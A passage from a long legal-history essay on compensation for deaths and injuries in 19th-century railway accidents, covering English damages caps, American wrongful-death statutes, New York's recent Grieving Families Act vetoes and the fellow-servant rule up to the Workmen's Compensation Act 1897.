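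### The quarrel over the verdict

A week after the trial, The Spectator called the verdict the "reductio ad absurdum" of the Act. It argued that a railway could charge more to carry muslin than salt, but had to carry every passenger who bought a ticket at the same fare, and no clerk could tell a landed proprietor from a bankrupt by looking at him. Pym's land also remained after his death, whereas a professional man's earning power would have ended. Inheritance law had left the younger children short of money, and would have done so even if he had died of cholera.

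The cholera comparison is weaker than it looks, because a careless company had deprived Pym's children of his future support, and the Act existed to make whoever did that pay. The magazine's argument about the will was stronger, because nobody could know that Pym would have treated the eight children alike, or left each of them more than his wife.

The Spectator wanted damages to cover only the loss of the dead person's services, up to a legal maximum of, say, one year's income. It pointed out that a shipowner's liability for lost cargo was already capped at the value of the ship. It also doubted that large awards made anyone careful, because shareholders paid them, directors lost money only through their own shares, and the engineer and the traffic manager paid nothing.

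Lord Campbell died eight days after the verdict. Newspapers soon reported that the chairmen of the main lines had met and planned a conference of every railway in the United Kingdom to decide how to take the question to Parliament. Then, within about a week in August and September 1861, trains collided in the Clayton Tunnel near Brighton and at Kentish Town in London. An MP later told the Commons that two collisions, evidently these, had killed 38 people and injured 498.

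Both crashes reflected badly on management. Before the Clayton collision, three trains had left Brighton in quick succession, none on time. At Kentish Town, a nineteen-year-old signalman's mistake put an excursion train with no fixed timetable in danger. He earned fourteen shillings a week and worked fifteen and a half hours one day and ten the next. *All the Year Round* suggested that the companies hold their conference in the Clayton Tunnel, if it were big enough.

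The magazine also answered The Spectator, in a reply preserved by Dickens Journals Online. It argued that the Act did little to protect a poor mechanic directly, because rich companies did not much mind paying the small sums due for his death. But all classes travelled on the same train, so the fear of killing some unknown rich man made the company careful with everyone. If Parliament cut the large awards, it would remove the only part of the Act that improved safety. Punch's *Life and Limb Valuation for Railways* had taken the opposite view in 1858, that scaling payments to wealth encouraged companies to protect the rich traveller and neglect the poor one.

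Which of them was right depends on how far rich and poor shared the same risks. A cracked rail threatened every carriage that passed over it, which supports *All the Year Round*'s view. But the Kentish Town victims were on a cheap excursion train, where a company had little reason to expect a passenger as rich as Pym.

### Caps, insurance and arbitration

Over the next decade Parliament considered three sets of limits on what a railway would have to pay for one passenger:

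| Proposal | First class | Second class | Third class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' bill, 1863 | £400 | £300 | £200 | Defeated, 90 votes to 70 |
| Clauses for workmen's tickets, from 1864 | – | – | £100 | Enacted for some London lines |
| Select committee, 1870 (only if juries kept these cases) | £1,000 | £500 | £300 | No government bill |

Sir James Fergusson, who admitted that he was acting for the companies, moved the 1863 bill on 13 May. In the debate (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*), he argued, as the Attorney General had in 1846, that one accident could cost a company very different sums for two passengers who had paid the same fare. The company learned only after the accident how much it owed for each passenger. By contrast, if it killed a racehorse, it owed the full value only if the owner had declared that value beforehand. The bill would limit compensation, but a passenger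 who thought his life was worth more could buy extra cover from the railway. In return, the bill would let dependants not covered by the 1846 Act claim.

In reply, the government pointed out a flaw in the comparison with goods. A carrier was strictly liable for lost goods, so it was fair to limit what he owed, but a railway was liable for a passenger's death only if it had been negligent. Under the bill, passengers would be buying insurance from the company against its own wrongdoing. They could already buy ordinary accident insurance with their tickets from the Railway Passengers Assurance Company, founded in 1849, and keep their full right to sue. The railways proposed that insurance should replace part of that right, though they never proposed making it compulsory.

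Parliament did accept a cap for the poorest passengers. When it required some London railways to run early trains for workmen at very low fares, often a penny, it limited damages to £100 a passenger and had an arbitrator appointed by the Board of Trade, not a jury, decide claims. In June 1866 the Earl of Zetland tried to strike out a clause that extended the limit to workmen's tickets on other trains. According to Hansard, the Duke of Richmond warned that the companies would withdraw the extra trains without the clause, and it stayed in. Lord Stanley of Alderley said the clause must not become a precedent.

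The companies based their case on the cost of compensating rich men's families, but the only cap they won applied to people whose families would have received smaller awards anyway. It would have cut the award to the family of the mason on 25 shillings a week, in the earlier example, from £600 to £100.

In 1867 the Royal Commission on Railways proposed a broader bargain, strict liability with a cap. Companies would be liable for every injury to a passenger that was not the passenger's own fault, in exchange for a limit on the amount. Shaw Lefevre and The Spectator's *Compensation for Railway Accidents* both described the proposal this way. The companies' spokesman, the Yorkshire MP Christopher Beckett Denison, later told the Commons that the commission wanted railways to answer for their own negligence, up to a limit that varied with the class of ticket. His account omitted liability without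 negligence, which would have cost the companies money.

Parliament did not adopt it. Under section 25 of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1868*, the Board of Trade could appoint an arbitrator to decide the compensation for a death or injury, but only if the company and the claimant applied together in writing, and the Board could still refuse. A widow who expected more from a jury could therefore refuse arbitration. Section 26 helped the companies challenge exaggerated injuries by letting a judge order an independent doctor to examine an injured claimant, but it did not reduce awards for deaths.

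Denison moved for a select committee in April 1870, believing he had the companies' unanimous support. His best example was a collision at New Cross in London, where the passengers had paid £16 in fares and the company had already paid them £45,000. The committee recommended replacing juries with a special tribunal that had legal, engineering and medical expertise. It saw no need for caps if Parliament set up the tribunal, and proposed those in the table as a fallback.

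By now The Spectator had changed its mind about caps. It agreed that juries were bad at arithmetic, and cited one that awarded £916 by averaging ten proposals of £1,000 and two of £500. But it thought that as long as passengers had to prove negligence, a cap would take away their main protection and give them nothing in return. It called the gap between £16 in fares and tens of thousands in damages "the only deterrent" to a company running excursion trains on a crowded line with overworked staff.

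Hansard records that in February 1871 the President of the Board of Trade, Chichester Fortescue, told the Commons he was not prepared to bring in a bill based on the report. A private member's bill the next month combined limits and arbitration with compulsory safety equipment, and the companies themselves opposed it. Fortescue said the companies would be in a better position to ask for lower liability once they had made travel safer.

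### What the companies paid, and how they settled

The legal historian R. W. Kostal studied these disputes in *Law and English Railway Capitalism* (1994). His main finding on accidents, quoted in Shiels's *The Tay Bridge disaster and the major personal injury claim* (2015), was that passengers generally won their lawsuits against railways and employees generally lost, as the judges intended. The companies were lobbying Parliament by the 1850s, but the main rules stayed in place from 1840 to 1875. According to Davidson's (1995) review, Kostal also counted passenger injury cases and traced the growth of the companies' legal departments. Kostal concluded that lawyers had held back the railways, while railway work helped to modernise the legal profession.

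The companies paid large sums in compensation, though these were small beside their income. Hansard gives nearly £500,000 for all compensation in 1868 and £469,255 in 1869, of which £333,000 went to passengers and the rest was for goods. Companies were selling about 305 million passenger tickets a year, so passenger claims cost them roughly a farthing (a quarter of an old penny) per ticket. Legal costs often added a fifth or a quarter to the compensation. The National Library of New Zealand's *Railway Accidents and Losses* puts total compensation for 1875 at just under £650,000, and passenger claims at about one and a half per cent of receipts.

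Small companies were less able to absorb such payments. In 1875 the London, Tilbury and Southend line paid £14,060 for personal injuries, about a third of its passenger receipts. In 1861 a train on the Whitehaven Junction Railway had an accident that damaged no carriages and broke no bones, yet 30 of its 34 passengers claimed. The claims cost the company £9,436, plus £741 in legal costs, more than two years' dividends at 5 per cent.

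Fergusson and Denison took this as proof of fraud. Denison said that juries sided with plaintiffs so regularly that companies paid claims they believed to be false rather than risk paying both sides' costs. Some claims certainly were false, but the people making these complaints wanted the law changed. The Spectator had also reported questionable tactics by the companies, whose medical witnesses would testify that a plaintiff had been far sicker before the accident.

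Shiels follows one settlement through the North British Railway's letters. In December 1879 the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed under a train, killing everyone on board, including David Jobson, a Dundee merchant of 41 with a wife and five children. His widow's solicitor first asked for £20,000 and came down in stages to £8,000. The railway asked for six years of Jobson's income tax returns, the rent of his house and the number of his servants. Its secretary then worked out that £3,500 would produce £175 a year for ever, and thought that enough to replace an income of £400. After several more meetings the two sides agreed on £5,400 plus the solicitor's costs.

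At the secretary's rate of 5 per cent, that sum would yield £270 a year, about two thirds of Jobson's income and roughly the share a man might have spent on his family. No such principle appears in the letters, though. The figure came out of bargaining, and in Scotland it could also cover grief. None of the claims from the disaster went to court.

The largest claims in England continued to grow. Papers Past's *Heavy Damages Against a Railway Company* reports the case of Dr Phillips, a London physician who earned about £6,000 a year before a collision in 1877 left him partly paralysed. A jury gave him £7,000. The judges ordered a new trial because this was too little, and the next jury gave him £16,000.

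### Whether liability made railways safer

Shaw Lefevre told the Commons in 1870 that Parliament's settled policy had been to hold railway companies responsible for their negligence, and not to interfere in how they ran their lines. If damages alone were enough to make railways safe, the accident figures should have shown it by then.

Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson, who brought in the 1871 bill, separated collisions, which he considered avoidable, from other accidents. In the four years to 1870, collisions killed 145 people and all other accidents killed 59. The worst year was 1870, when collisions killed 62, even though the companies were paying out hundreds of thousands of pounds a year in compensation.

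The Board of Trade's inspectors recommended the block system more often than any other remedy. It kept a fixed stretch of line between trains instead of an interval of a few minutes. On one busy stretch of the Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway, the rules let trains follow each other two minutes apart. The inspectors urged companies to adopt the block system 28 times in 1868 and 1869 and 25 times in 1870, but they could not order it on a line already open.

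Selwin-Ibbetson compared the companies. The South Eastern had the block system on 327 miles and no collisions in 1870. The London and North Western had it on only 69 of its 1,477 miles, and had 29 collisions, which killed 13 people and injured 310. George Leeman, who spoke for the railways, answered that the North Western's engines had run 25 million miles that year through some of the busiest districts in the country. That objection is fair, but it does not fully explain the difference in collisions. The Midland had nine collisions in 17 million miles, less than half the North Western's rate, and it also had the block system on only a small part of its network.

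Every company in this comparison faced the same law of damages, so liability cannot explain why some were safer than others. Liability may have raised the general standard of safety. Leeman said it was in the directors' interest to adopt sound improvements because they had to pay the claims after an accident, and several lines did install the block system without being ordered to. But the threat of damages evidently failed to prompt many improvements. The North Western decided to adopt the system more widely only after a run of bad collisions in the winter of 1870, when it was also facing public anger and a bill in Parliament.

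The strongest argument against direct regulation came from one of the inspectors, Captain Tyler. He favoured the block system but feared that if the Board of Trade gave orders, responsibility would move from the directors to the Board. A railway director, Samuel Laing, bore out this fear when he told the 1870 committee that he would feel free from responsibility if he obeyed such orders. This is a poor reason to leave the inspectors without powers, but it is a reason to keep liability alongside regulation, so that a company which followed the rules could still be negligent.

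Inspection could also make liability work better. Stephen Cave, a former minister at the Board of Trade, recalled companies that politely ignored advice about dangerous stations and crossings. All he could do was tell them that he hoped a jury would remember it when assessing damages. Parliament strengthened inspection first. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) required companies to report any accident that killed or injured anyone, including their own workers.

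In 1889, a collision near Armagh in Ireland killed about eighty people, many of them children on a Sunday school outing. Parliament then gave the Board of Trade power to compel railways to use the block system and continuous brakes, which act on every carriage, on passenger lines. By then, railways had been liable for unlimited damages to bereaved families for 43 years, and some had still not installed equipment that inspectors had been recommending since the 1860s.

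## American death statutes: Massachusetts 1840 and New York 1847

English railway companies asked Parliament in the 1860s for a general limit on damages and never got one, though companies in several American states already had one. American courts came to accept Lord Ellenborough's rule that a death gave no civil claim, so state legislatures had the same gap to fill as Parliament. They could follow the Massachusetts statute of 1840, which fined the carrier and gave the money to the victim's family, or Lord Campbell's Act, which New York copied in 1847.

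Before either statute, some American laws already directed money to the family of someone killed. *American Fatal Accident Statutes* (Malone, 1965) traces them back to 1647, when the Massachusetts Bay Colony set a £100 fine for a death on a defective road or bridge. The body responsible for the road paid the fine to the victim's parents, wife and children. From 1839, Kentucky let the widow and children of a man killed in a duel sue everyone who had taken part. *Grieving Families Act 2026* (Tenenbaum, 2026), by a New York injury lawyer, is therefore wrong to call New York the first state to allow recovery.

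### The Massachusetts fine

The 1840 law covered passengers who died through the carelessness of a railroad, steamboat or stagecoach owner, or of anyone else who carried the public for payment. When an employee was at fault, the law applied only if the employee was unfit for the job or had shown gross negligence, a serious departure from reasonable care.

Under the Massachusetts statute, a prosecutor, not the family, brought the case by obtaining an indictment, the formal charge that opens a serious criminal case. A convicted company paid a fine of $500 to $5,000, which the executor or administrator received for the widow and heirs. The fine resembled a deodand paid to the family, but it had fixed limits and did not depend on the value of the train.

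On 13 January 1840 the steamboat *Lexington* caught fire in Long Island Sound on its way from Manhattan to Connecticut. According to Soundings' *Lessons from the Lexington*, all but four of the roughly 150 people aboard died, and the news inflamed the public. Massachusetts passed its law the same year and included steamboats, but no direct evidence links the law to the fire. Malone thought that lawmakers of the period usually acted after some vivid misfortune, but he named none behind this law. The legislature also already had a model in the old road fine, which was still in force.

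### The Hewins family and *Carey v Berkshire Railroad*

On a snowy day in the early 1840s, Joseph Hewins, a Berkshire Railroad worker, was bringing his crew back to the station in a railway car when the switchman mistakenly sent the car towards the closed door of an engine house. It smashed through the door and threw Hewins out. He died within a day, leaving his wife, Eliza Ann, and three children with no support. American Heritage's *Suing The Railroad* (2026) tells the story and reports that the state's highest court left Mrs Hewins with no claim.

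The magazine does not name the lawsuit, but it is probably *Carey v. Berkshire Railroad*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1848, because the railroad and the outcome match. The 1840 fine could not have helped the family, because Hewins was an employee and the law protected only passengers.

Justice Metcalf, who gave the judgment in *Carey*, rejected two lawsuits over deaths. He looked for an English decision that allowed such a claim and found only Ellenborough's ruling against one. He said the railroads could not rely on the idea that a civil wrong merged into a felony, because neither death involved a felony. In one American case, *Ford v Monroe*, a New York father whose ten-year-old son was killed by a carriage had recovered the value of eleven years of the boy's work. Metcalf gave the case little weight because nobody in it had argued about whether the father could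 sue. It still gives some support to Malcolm Mason's view that American courts had been allowing these claims. Metcalf believed that French and Scottish law would have allowed them too, but he left any change to the legislature.

He then compared the 1840 law with the new English Act. An English jury measured what each relative had lost. In Massachusetts, the fine depended on how much the company was to blame, and the family received it "as a gratuity from the commonwealth".

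Suppose the mason, the lawyer and the bachelor from the earlier example all died as passengers in one Massachusetts crash. If the company's fault justified a fine of $2,000, each man's heirs would get $2,000. If its conduct was much worse, the heirs of each might get $5,000. This avoided the problem English companies complained of, that the same wrong could cost them very different sums. But the mason's widow, with two children, would get no more than the bachelor's brother, and she would get nothing unless a prosecutor took up the case.

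Judges gave different accounts of the fine's purpose. In *Commonwealth v. Eastern Railroad* (1855), Justice Dewey of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court wrote that a leading purpose of the law was to provide for widows and children, despite its criminal form. In January 1883 the same court again emphasised punishment. It held that a railroad could not escape the fine by showing that the dead passenger had been careless, although an English family would have lost on the same facts. The court reasoned that a victim's carelessness was no defence to manslaughter. The legislature had also required due care from other people killed by trains but had not mentioned it for passengers.

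Massachusetts extended the law piece by piece. From 1853, the fine also covered people who were not passengers, if they had been careful and did not work for the railroad. Malone dates the inclusion of railroad workers to 1883 and a general law on deaths to 1898. Families gained a civil remedy in the 1880s, but until 1907 they had to prove gross negligence if an employee had caused the death. When Malone wrote in 1965, Massachusetts juries still set damages by the degree of the defendant's fault.

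### New York's version and the missing husband

The New York Act of 1847, like the English Act, let the dead person's representative sue anyone, not just a carrier, for the family's loss. The text of the New York Act limited damages to pecuniary loss, a limit that English judges did not read into their own Act until 1852.

The New York legislature also changed who could benefit. The English Act named the wife, husband, parents and children. New York's Act named the "widow and next of kin", a phrase that most other states adopted. A husband was legally neither, so he had no claim of his own for his wife's death, although she could claim for his. In *Dickins v New York Central Railroad*, a childless husband sued as administrator of his dead wife's estate and could recover only for the loss to her next of kin, who were her sisters.

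Part of the explanation is how Americans were coming to think about the family. In older accident cases, a master sued for the lost services of a servant, slave, wife or child, as the father did in *Ford v Monroe*. The death statutes replaced this with claims for lost wages and support, on the assumption that a man worked for wages and a woman stayed at home and depended on him. On that assumption, a widow had lost her income, but a widower had not.

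This probably explains why legislators did not notice the husband's omission, but English lawmakers held similar views about marriage and still included him. American legislators may also have left him out unintentionally by borrowing their list of relatives from inheritance law. The Illinois Act of 1853, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Company v. Barron*, divided the damages in the same way as the property of someone who died without a will.

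### The $5,000 caps and Judge Barron's death

New York added a damages cap of $5,000 in 1849, two years after its original Act. Illinois included the same cap from the start. Malone describes legislators who wanted to respond to railway deaths but feared making transport too expensive to build and run. A cap let them give families a claim while limiting the damages for each death.

The cap reduced awards most for the families of high earners. At just under five dollars to the pound, the £600 award to the mason's family would have been about $2,900, well below the limit. The lawyer's family lost about £10,400, or $50,000, and would have received a tenth of that.

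Judge William Barron's case shows how a jury worked under the cap. On the morning of 8 January 1862, he took an Illinois Central train from Hyde Park to Chicago. It was running seven to ten minutes late on a slippery track. A Michigan Central express, running half an hour late on the same line, came up behind it at speed. The conductor ordered the passengers out, and Barron was leaving the car when the express hit it.

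He was 35 and unmarried. His term as a county judge had just ended, and he was returning to legal practice, which had earned him about $3,000 a year before his election. His father, to whom he left an estate of $35,000, sued.

The railroad argued that nobody had lost any money. Barron had supported no one, so his relatives had no legal right to anything from him. His father had also inherited seven times the maximum damages the law allowed. The railroad blamed the accident on the other company's express train.

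In *Barron v. Illinois Cent. R. Co.*, tried in the Circuit Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Justice Davis told the jurors to ignore the family's grief and not to punish the company. He asked them to consider how much Barron would probably have added to his estate, since his relatives might have inherited it. They could allow for the chance that Barron would have lost money in business, or married and left everything to a wife and children. On fault, Davis said that a company that let another company's trains use its track remained responsible to its own passengers.

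The jurors awarded $3,750 and, as usual, did not explain the figure, but they might have reached it by a rough calculation like this one. If Barron had saved $500 a year for another 35 years, those savings would have been worth about $7,250 in 1862, at 6 per cent interest. Halving that to allow for the chance that he would marry or lose money in business gives about $3,600. If the jurors had been sure the savings would reach his relatives, they could still have awarded no more than $5,000.

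The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in its December 1866 term. Justice Nelson wrote that the Act required only that the claimant be a widow or next of kin, and that judges should not also require a legal right to the deceased's support. This went further than the Franklin case, where the son had been helping his father. The Illinois jury had to guess how much a man would have saved, whether he would have married and how his business would have fared over 35 years. The railroad's lawyer objected that this was speculation on uncertainties piled on uncertainties. The Barrons' lawyer answered by citing the *Pym* verdict, which was more than twelve times the Illinois maximum.

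Some states kept their caps longer than others. New York's 1894 constitution barred the legislature from capping damages for a death. Illinois raised its limit in steps and abolished it in 1967. Missouri raised the $5,000 maximum in its general rule to $15,000 in 1945.

### Two rules in one statute

Malone counts sixteen states that adopted special rules for railroad deaths between 1840 and 1887. Massachusetts, Maine, New Hampshire and Arkansas began with a law for railroads or other carriers and added a general one later. Ten others put a carrier rule and a general rule in the same statute.

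Malone admits he can only guess why. Legislators in the 1850s had two untested and contradictory examples, and some may have settled the argument by adopting both. Judges were also still working out when a company should be liable for its employees' actions, which made a special rule for railroads seem necessary.

The combinations were often odd. In Rhode Island, a carrier was liable for negligence, but anyone else was liable only for a "wrongful act". In 1880 the state's highest court refused a claim by the parents of a child who fell into a cistern carelessly left uncovered, because leaving it open was an omission rather than an act.

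Kentucky's 1854 statute shows how badly such a law could go wrong. If a railroad's negligence killed someone who did not work for it, the victim's representative could recover the kind of damages the victim could have claimed for an injury. Against any other defendant, the representative had to prove "willful neglect" and received punitive damages, which are based on the defendant's fault rather than the family's loss. The statute therefore gave a family no claim against a careless coachman or factory owner. In 1876 the court refused a claim over a deliberate assault, on the ground that an intentional killing was worse than willful neglect. The widow might have had a claim under a separate statute if the attacker had carried a deadly weapon.

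In 1873 the legislature tried to help by letting the widow or heirs sue under the general rule. The court decided that "heirs" meant children and that the rule now existed only for widows and children. After that, a father could not recover under it for a dead child, nor a husband for his wife. The railroad rule still had no such restriction. By about 1890 the position was this:

| Claim under the Kentucky statute | Victim left a widow or child | Victim left neither |
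|---|---|---|
| Railroad, negligence | Compensation | Compensation |
| Railroad, wilful neglect | Punitive damages | Nothing |
| Anyone else, negligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anyone else, wilful neglect | Punitive damages | Nothing |

The second row is the strangest, because alleging worse conduct could defeat the claim. If a railroad killed a bachelor through ordinary carelessness, his estate could recover. If his representative accused the company of wilful neglect, the claim fell under the general rule, and the court could dismiss it because he had left no widow or child.

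Delegates to the state's constitutional convention complained about these decisions in 1890. The following year, voters approved a constitutional provision for a single right of action, modelled on Lord Campbell's Act. Undoing the statute's design had taken 37 years, although every later decision had made the problem clearer.

Missouri adopted another combination in 1855, and Colorado and New Mexico copied it. This time the carrier paid a penalty and everyone else paid for the loss:

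| State | Death caused by a carrier | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | $5,000 | Pecuniary loss, up to $5,000 |
| Colorado | $3,000 to $5,000 | Pecuniary loss, up to $5,000 |
| New Mexico | $5,000 | Pecuniary loss, no limit |

In Missouri, the carrier rule was always at least as good for the family. New Mexico had set no limit on compensation for other deaths, so a family with a large loss did better if someone other than a carrier was responsible. This became important when motor traffic arrived, because the courts treated taxis and buses as carriers. If a private driver carelessly killed a pedestrian, the dependants could recover their whole loss, but if a taxi driver did so, they could recover only the fixed sum. New Mexico increased that sum in 1931 and 1947, and did not abolish it until 1955.

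Some of these states, including Kentucky and Rhode Island in the 1890s, switched to the English model because their own had visibly failed. New York had chosen the English model at the start, and its version has proved very hard to change.

### New York's rule in 2026

New York families still recover only pecuniary loss, which includes lost income and household services, funeral costs, and the guidance a parent would have given to young children. The victim's own pain before death is a separate claim. The state's highest court confirmed in 1980 that families cannot recover for grief or lost companionship. Tenenbaum, describing the results for his clients, writes that parents may recover very little for a child with no earnings, and that a retired person's family recovers little more than funeral costs and the value of some lost household help. New York NOW's *Hochul Vetoes Grieving Families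 Act for a Third Time* reports that only one other state has a similar restriction.

Legislators have introduced bills to allow damages for grief in every session since 2009–2010, according to the New York State Senate (2015). The legislature first passed one, the Grieving Families Act, in June 2022. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed amendments at the last moment, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the sponsors rejected them. She vetoed the bill on 30 January 2023, a revised version that December, and another a year later.

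The fourth version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the estates, powers and trusts law* (2025), removes the word "pecuniary" from the general description of damages and adds "grief or anguish" and lost companionship. It extends the claim to domestic partners and to people who had acted as parents to the victim or whom the victim had raised, and gives families three years to sue instead of two. It also applies to claims that arose on or after 1 January 2022, which seriously concerned insurers because they had set their premiums for those years under the old rule. The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 10, and Hochul vetoed it on 5 December 2025.

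Governor Hochul has objected to the bill's cost. Khan (2023), in *New York governor vetoes change to wrongful death statute*, reports that she favoured changing the law but feared higher insurance premiums and damage to public hospitals' finances. Big I New York's *Gov. Hochul Vetoes "Wrongful Death" Bill*, from an association of insurance agents, adds that families can already recover all their economic losses. That is true, but the bill was meant to help the families with the smallest economic losses. The cost argument is stronger, since payments for grief would add to nearly every claim and hospitals would pass on at least some of the expense. A fixed award like the English one would be easier to predict, but the New York bill left the amount to juries.

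The rule is harder to change because the legislature itself limited damages to pecuniary injuries in the old Act. Judges can't decide to include grief, so a change needs the approval of both chambers and the governor, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Tenenbaum reports that the 2025 majorities were large enough to override, but the legislature did not try.

Sponsors reintroduced the same text in May 2026, but it had not passed both chambers when the session ended in June. Such bills lapsed because 2026 was the second year of a two-year cycle, according to the state's association of family doctors (NYSAFP, 2026). Supporters will have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

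## Railway workers, from the fellow-servant rule to the laws of 1897 and 1908

The first death statutes did little for railway workers' families. Massachusetts's 1840 fine did not apply to employees' deaths, and in 1850 English judges rejected a claim that a railway labourer's widow brought under Lord Campbell's Act. Between 1872 and 1875, about 1,300 people a year died on British railways and more than 4,000 a year were injured. According to Oliphant, over half of these casualties were employees, yet most of the reported lawsuits concerned passengers.

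The main obstacle was the fellow-servant rule, which English lawyers called common employment. It prevented workers from suing their employer for injuries caused by a co-worker.

### A butcher's van and an engineman's hand

Lawyers usually trace the fellow-servant rule to an accident with a butcher's van in May 1835. The butcher, Thomas Fowler, sent his servant Charles Priestley to market with a van so full of mutton that its four horses could not move it. The driver, another servant, told Fowler he ought to be ashamed of the load, and Fowler called him a damned fool. Near Peterborough the axle gave way, and about four hundredweight of meat fell on Priestley and broke his thigh. He spent nineteen weeks at an inn, where his treatment cost his father £50. A jury awarded Priestley £100.

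In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger said the principle behind the claim would carry the courts "to an alarming extent", allowing a footman to sue his master because the coachman was drunk or because a chambermaid had given him a damp bed. He added that a servant could refuse dangerous work and usually knew the danger at least as well as his master did.

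Stein's *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence* (2003) argues that later lawyers misread the case. Nobody at the trial suggested that a fellow servant had been careless. Priestley's lawyers tried and failed to establish that a master must take care for his servants' safety. Stein is persuasive about the trial, although Abinger's example of a drunken coachman points towards the later rule.

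The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court stated the fellow-servant rule clearly in 1842, in the case of Nicholas Farwell. He drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Rail Road at two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837 his train ran off the line at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand.

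In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*, Chief Justice Shaw accepted that an employer is liable to strangers for its servants' carelessness. But Farwell had a contract with the company, and the law presumed his wages already paid him for the risks of the job, including careless colleagues. Shaw also thought the rule would make work safer, because workers could watch one another, report carelessness, and leave if the company did nothing about it.

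Farwell's side objected that people in different departments, working far apart, could not watch one another. Shaw replied that judges could not say where one department ended and another began. Two blacksmiths at neighbouring fires might work independently, he said, while ropemakers hundreds of feet apart worked on the same rope. His examples show that the line would be hard to draw, but not how an engineman could protect himself from a switchman down the track. But Shaw rested the rule mainly on the employment contract. He thought that if different companies had owned the track and the engines, the engineman might have been able to sue the track's owner over the switchman's mistake.

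His argument about wages is also doubtful. Farwell earned more as an engineman, but the agreed facts did not show how much of the difference, if any, paid for danger rather than skill.

Other American courts adopted the rule within a few years. The opinion in *The Madison & Indianapolis Railroad Co. v. Bacon* lists South Carolina in 1841, Georgia in 1846 and New York in 1851. The Georgia court applied it only to free white workers. Shaw's reasoning did not fit enslaved workers, who could not bargain over wages or resign, and any damages would have gone to their owners.

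### Mrs Hutchinson's claim

In *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850), a labourer died when the carriage he was travelling in collided with another of the company's carriages. His widow sued under the 1846 Act, which gave a family a claim only if the victim could have sued had he lived. Her lawyer asked why a servant should have no remedy where a stranger would have one. The company answered that a servant accepts the ordinary risks of his work.

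The Court of Exchequer agreed with the company. Hutchinson could not have sued over his fellow workers' carelessness, so his widow could not either, unless the company had employed incompetent people. If a passenger had died in the same collision, his widow could have won by proving that carelessness.

The court decided *Wigmore v Jay* alongside it. A bricklayer had died when scaffolding with an unsound pole collapsed. His widow's lawyer argued that the foreman in charge was his superior, not his fellow servant, but the judges made no exception for foremen. Stein regards these two decisions as the rule's true origin in England. In 1858 the House of Lords confirmed the rule for England and Scotland. Scottish families had been able to sue over a death long before English ones, but the rule now barred their claims too when a fellow worker was at fault.

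A railway company acts almost entirely through its employees, so the fellow-servant rule removed most of its liability to its own workforce. In *Morgan v The Vale Of Neath Railway Company* (1865), the judges held that anyone whose job brought him into contact with the trains accepted the risk of carelessness by the staff who ran them, however different their work. According to *Master's Liability to Servant*, Robert Lowe, who chaired a House of Commons committee on the subject in the 1870s, complained that the law made a platelayer, who maintained the track, the fellow servant of the station-master.

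Employers had two further defences. One was contributory negligence, which defeated a claim if the victim had been careless. It applied to passengers too, but was a greater threat to people who worked all day among moving wagons. The other was assumed risk, which barred claims from anyone who had freely accepted a known danger. A man who saw that a machine was unsafe and kept working, perhaps for fear of losing his job, could lose his claim. The House of Lords softened this rule in 1891 by holding that knowing about a danger was different from agreeing to bear it.

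Many workers never sued because they feared dismissal. Judges commonly believed that workmen caused most industrial accidents and needed a reason to be careful. But Esbester (2006) points out in *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* that when the courts excluded employees' claims, they removed the companies' financial incentive to make the work safer.

### The vote, and the Act of 1880

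The miners' unions challenged the rule in court and lost. Their prospects in Parliament improved after an 1867 reform gave many more working men the vote, and in 1874 voters elected the first trade unionists to the Commons. Several bills to limit or abolish the employers' defences failed during the 1870s. Employers' liability became a significant issue in the 1880 general election, and Parliament passed the Employers' Liability Act that year.

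The Act lifted the fellow-servant rule only in certain cases, such as when the careless worker was in charge of signals, points or a train. A worker's family still had to prove negligence and overcome the other two defences. Damages could not exceed three years' earnings for someone in the same grade, and an employer could escape the Act by getting workers to sign away its protection. The unions kept campaigning to abolish the rule.

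### The Workmen's Compensation Act 1897

The Conservative government that took office in 1895 chose a different solution, the Workmen's Compensation Act 1897, which made employers pay for accidents "arising out of and in the course of the employment", whether or not anyone had been careless. Germany had introduced accident insurance for workers in 1884, but Robinson's *Employers' Liability*, an 1898 barrister's handbook, called the principle new to England. Employers would now treat accidents as part of the cost of doing business.

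The 1897 Act initially covered railways, factories, mines, quarries, engineering works and some building sites. An injured worker received up to half his average weekly earnings, capped at £1 a week, but nothing for the first two weeks. Joseph Chamberlain, defending the bill in the Commons, said it was for the "wounded soldiers of industry" and that workers could be expected to provide for minor injuries themselves. An arbitrator settled disputes.

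Hansard's *Scale and Conditions of Compensation* sets out the payments for a death:

- A family wholly dependent on the worker received his last three years' earnings or £150, whichever was larger, up to £300.
- Relatives who depended on him only in part received a reasonable sum within the same limit.
- If he had no dependants, the employer paid up to £10 for his medical care and burial.

Suppose the mason in the earlier example, who earned 25 shillings a week, had been repairing a bridge for a railway company when he died. His family would receive three years' wages, or £195 (156 weeks at 25 shillings). A labourer on 18 shillings a week had earned about £140 in three years, so his family would get the minimum of £150. An engine driver on 45 shillings had earned £351, so his family would get the maximum of £300.

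Robinson's comparison of the three laws gives the mason's widow these choices:

| Law | What she had to prove | If he had been careless too | Most she could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1846 Act alone | Negligence, and not merely a workmate's | Nothing | No limit; perhaps £600 from a jury |
| 1880 Act | Negligence, including a workmate's in the listed situations | Nothing | £195 |
| 1897 Act | That he died in an accident at work | Full payment, unless his misconduct was serious and wilful | £195 |

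The 1897 Act therefore guaranteed her the most she could have won under the 1880 Act. She received only about a third of the £600 that a jury might have given a passenger's widow, but she did not have to win a lawsuit. If her chance of winning £600 was less than about one in three, the fixed payment was worth more to her, even before legal fees. Most later workers' compensation laws are based on this exchange of limited sums for certain payment.

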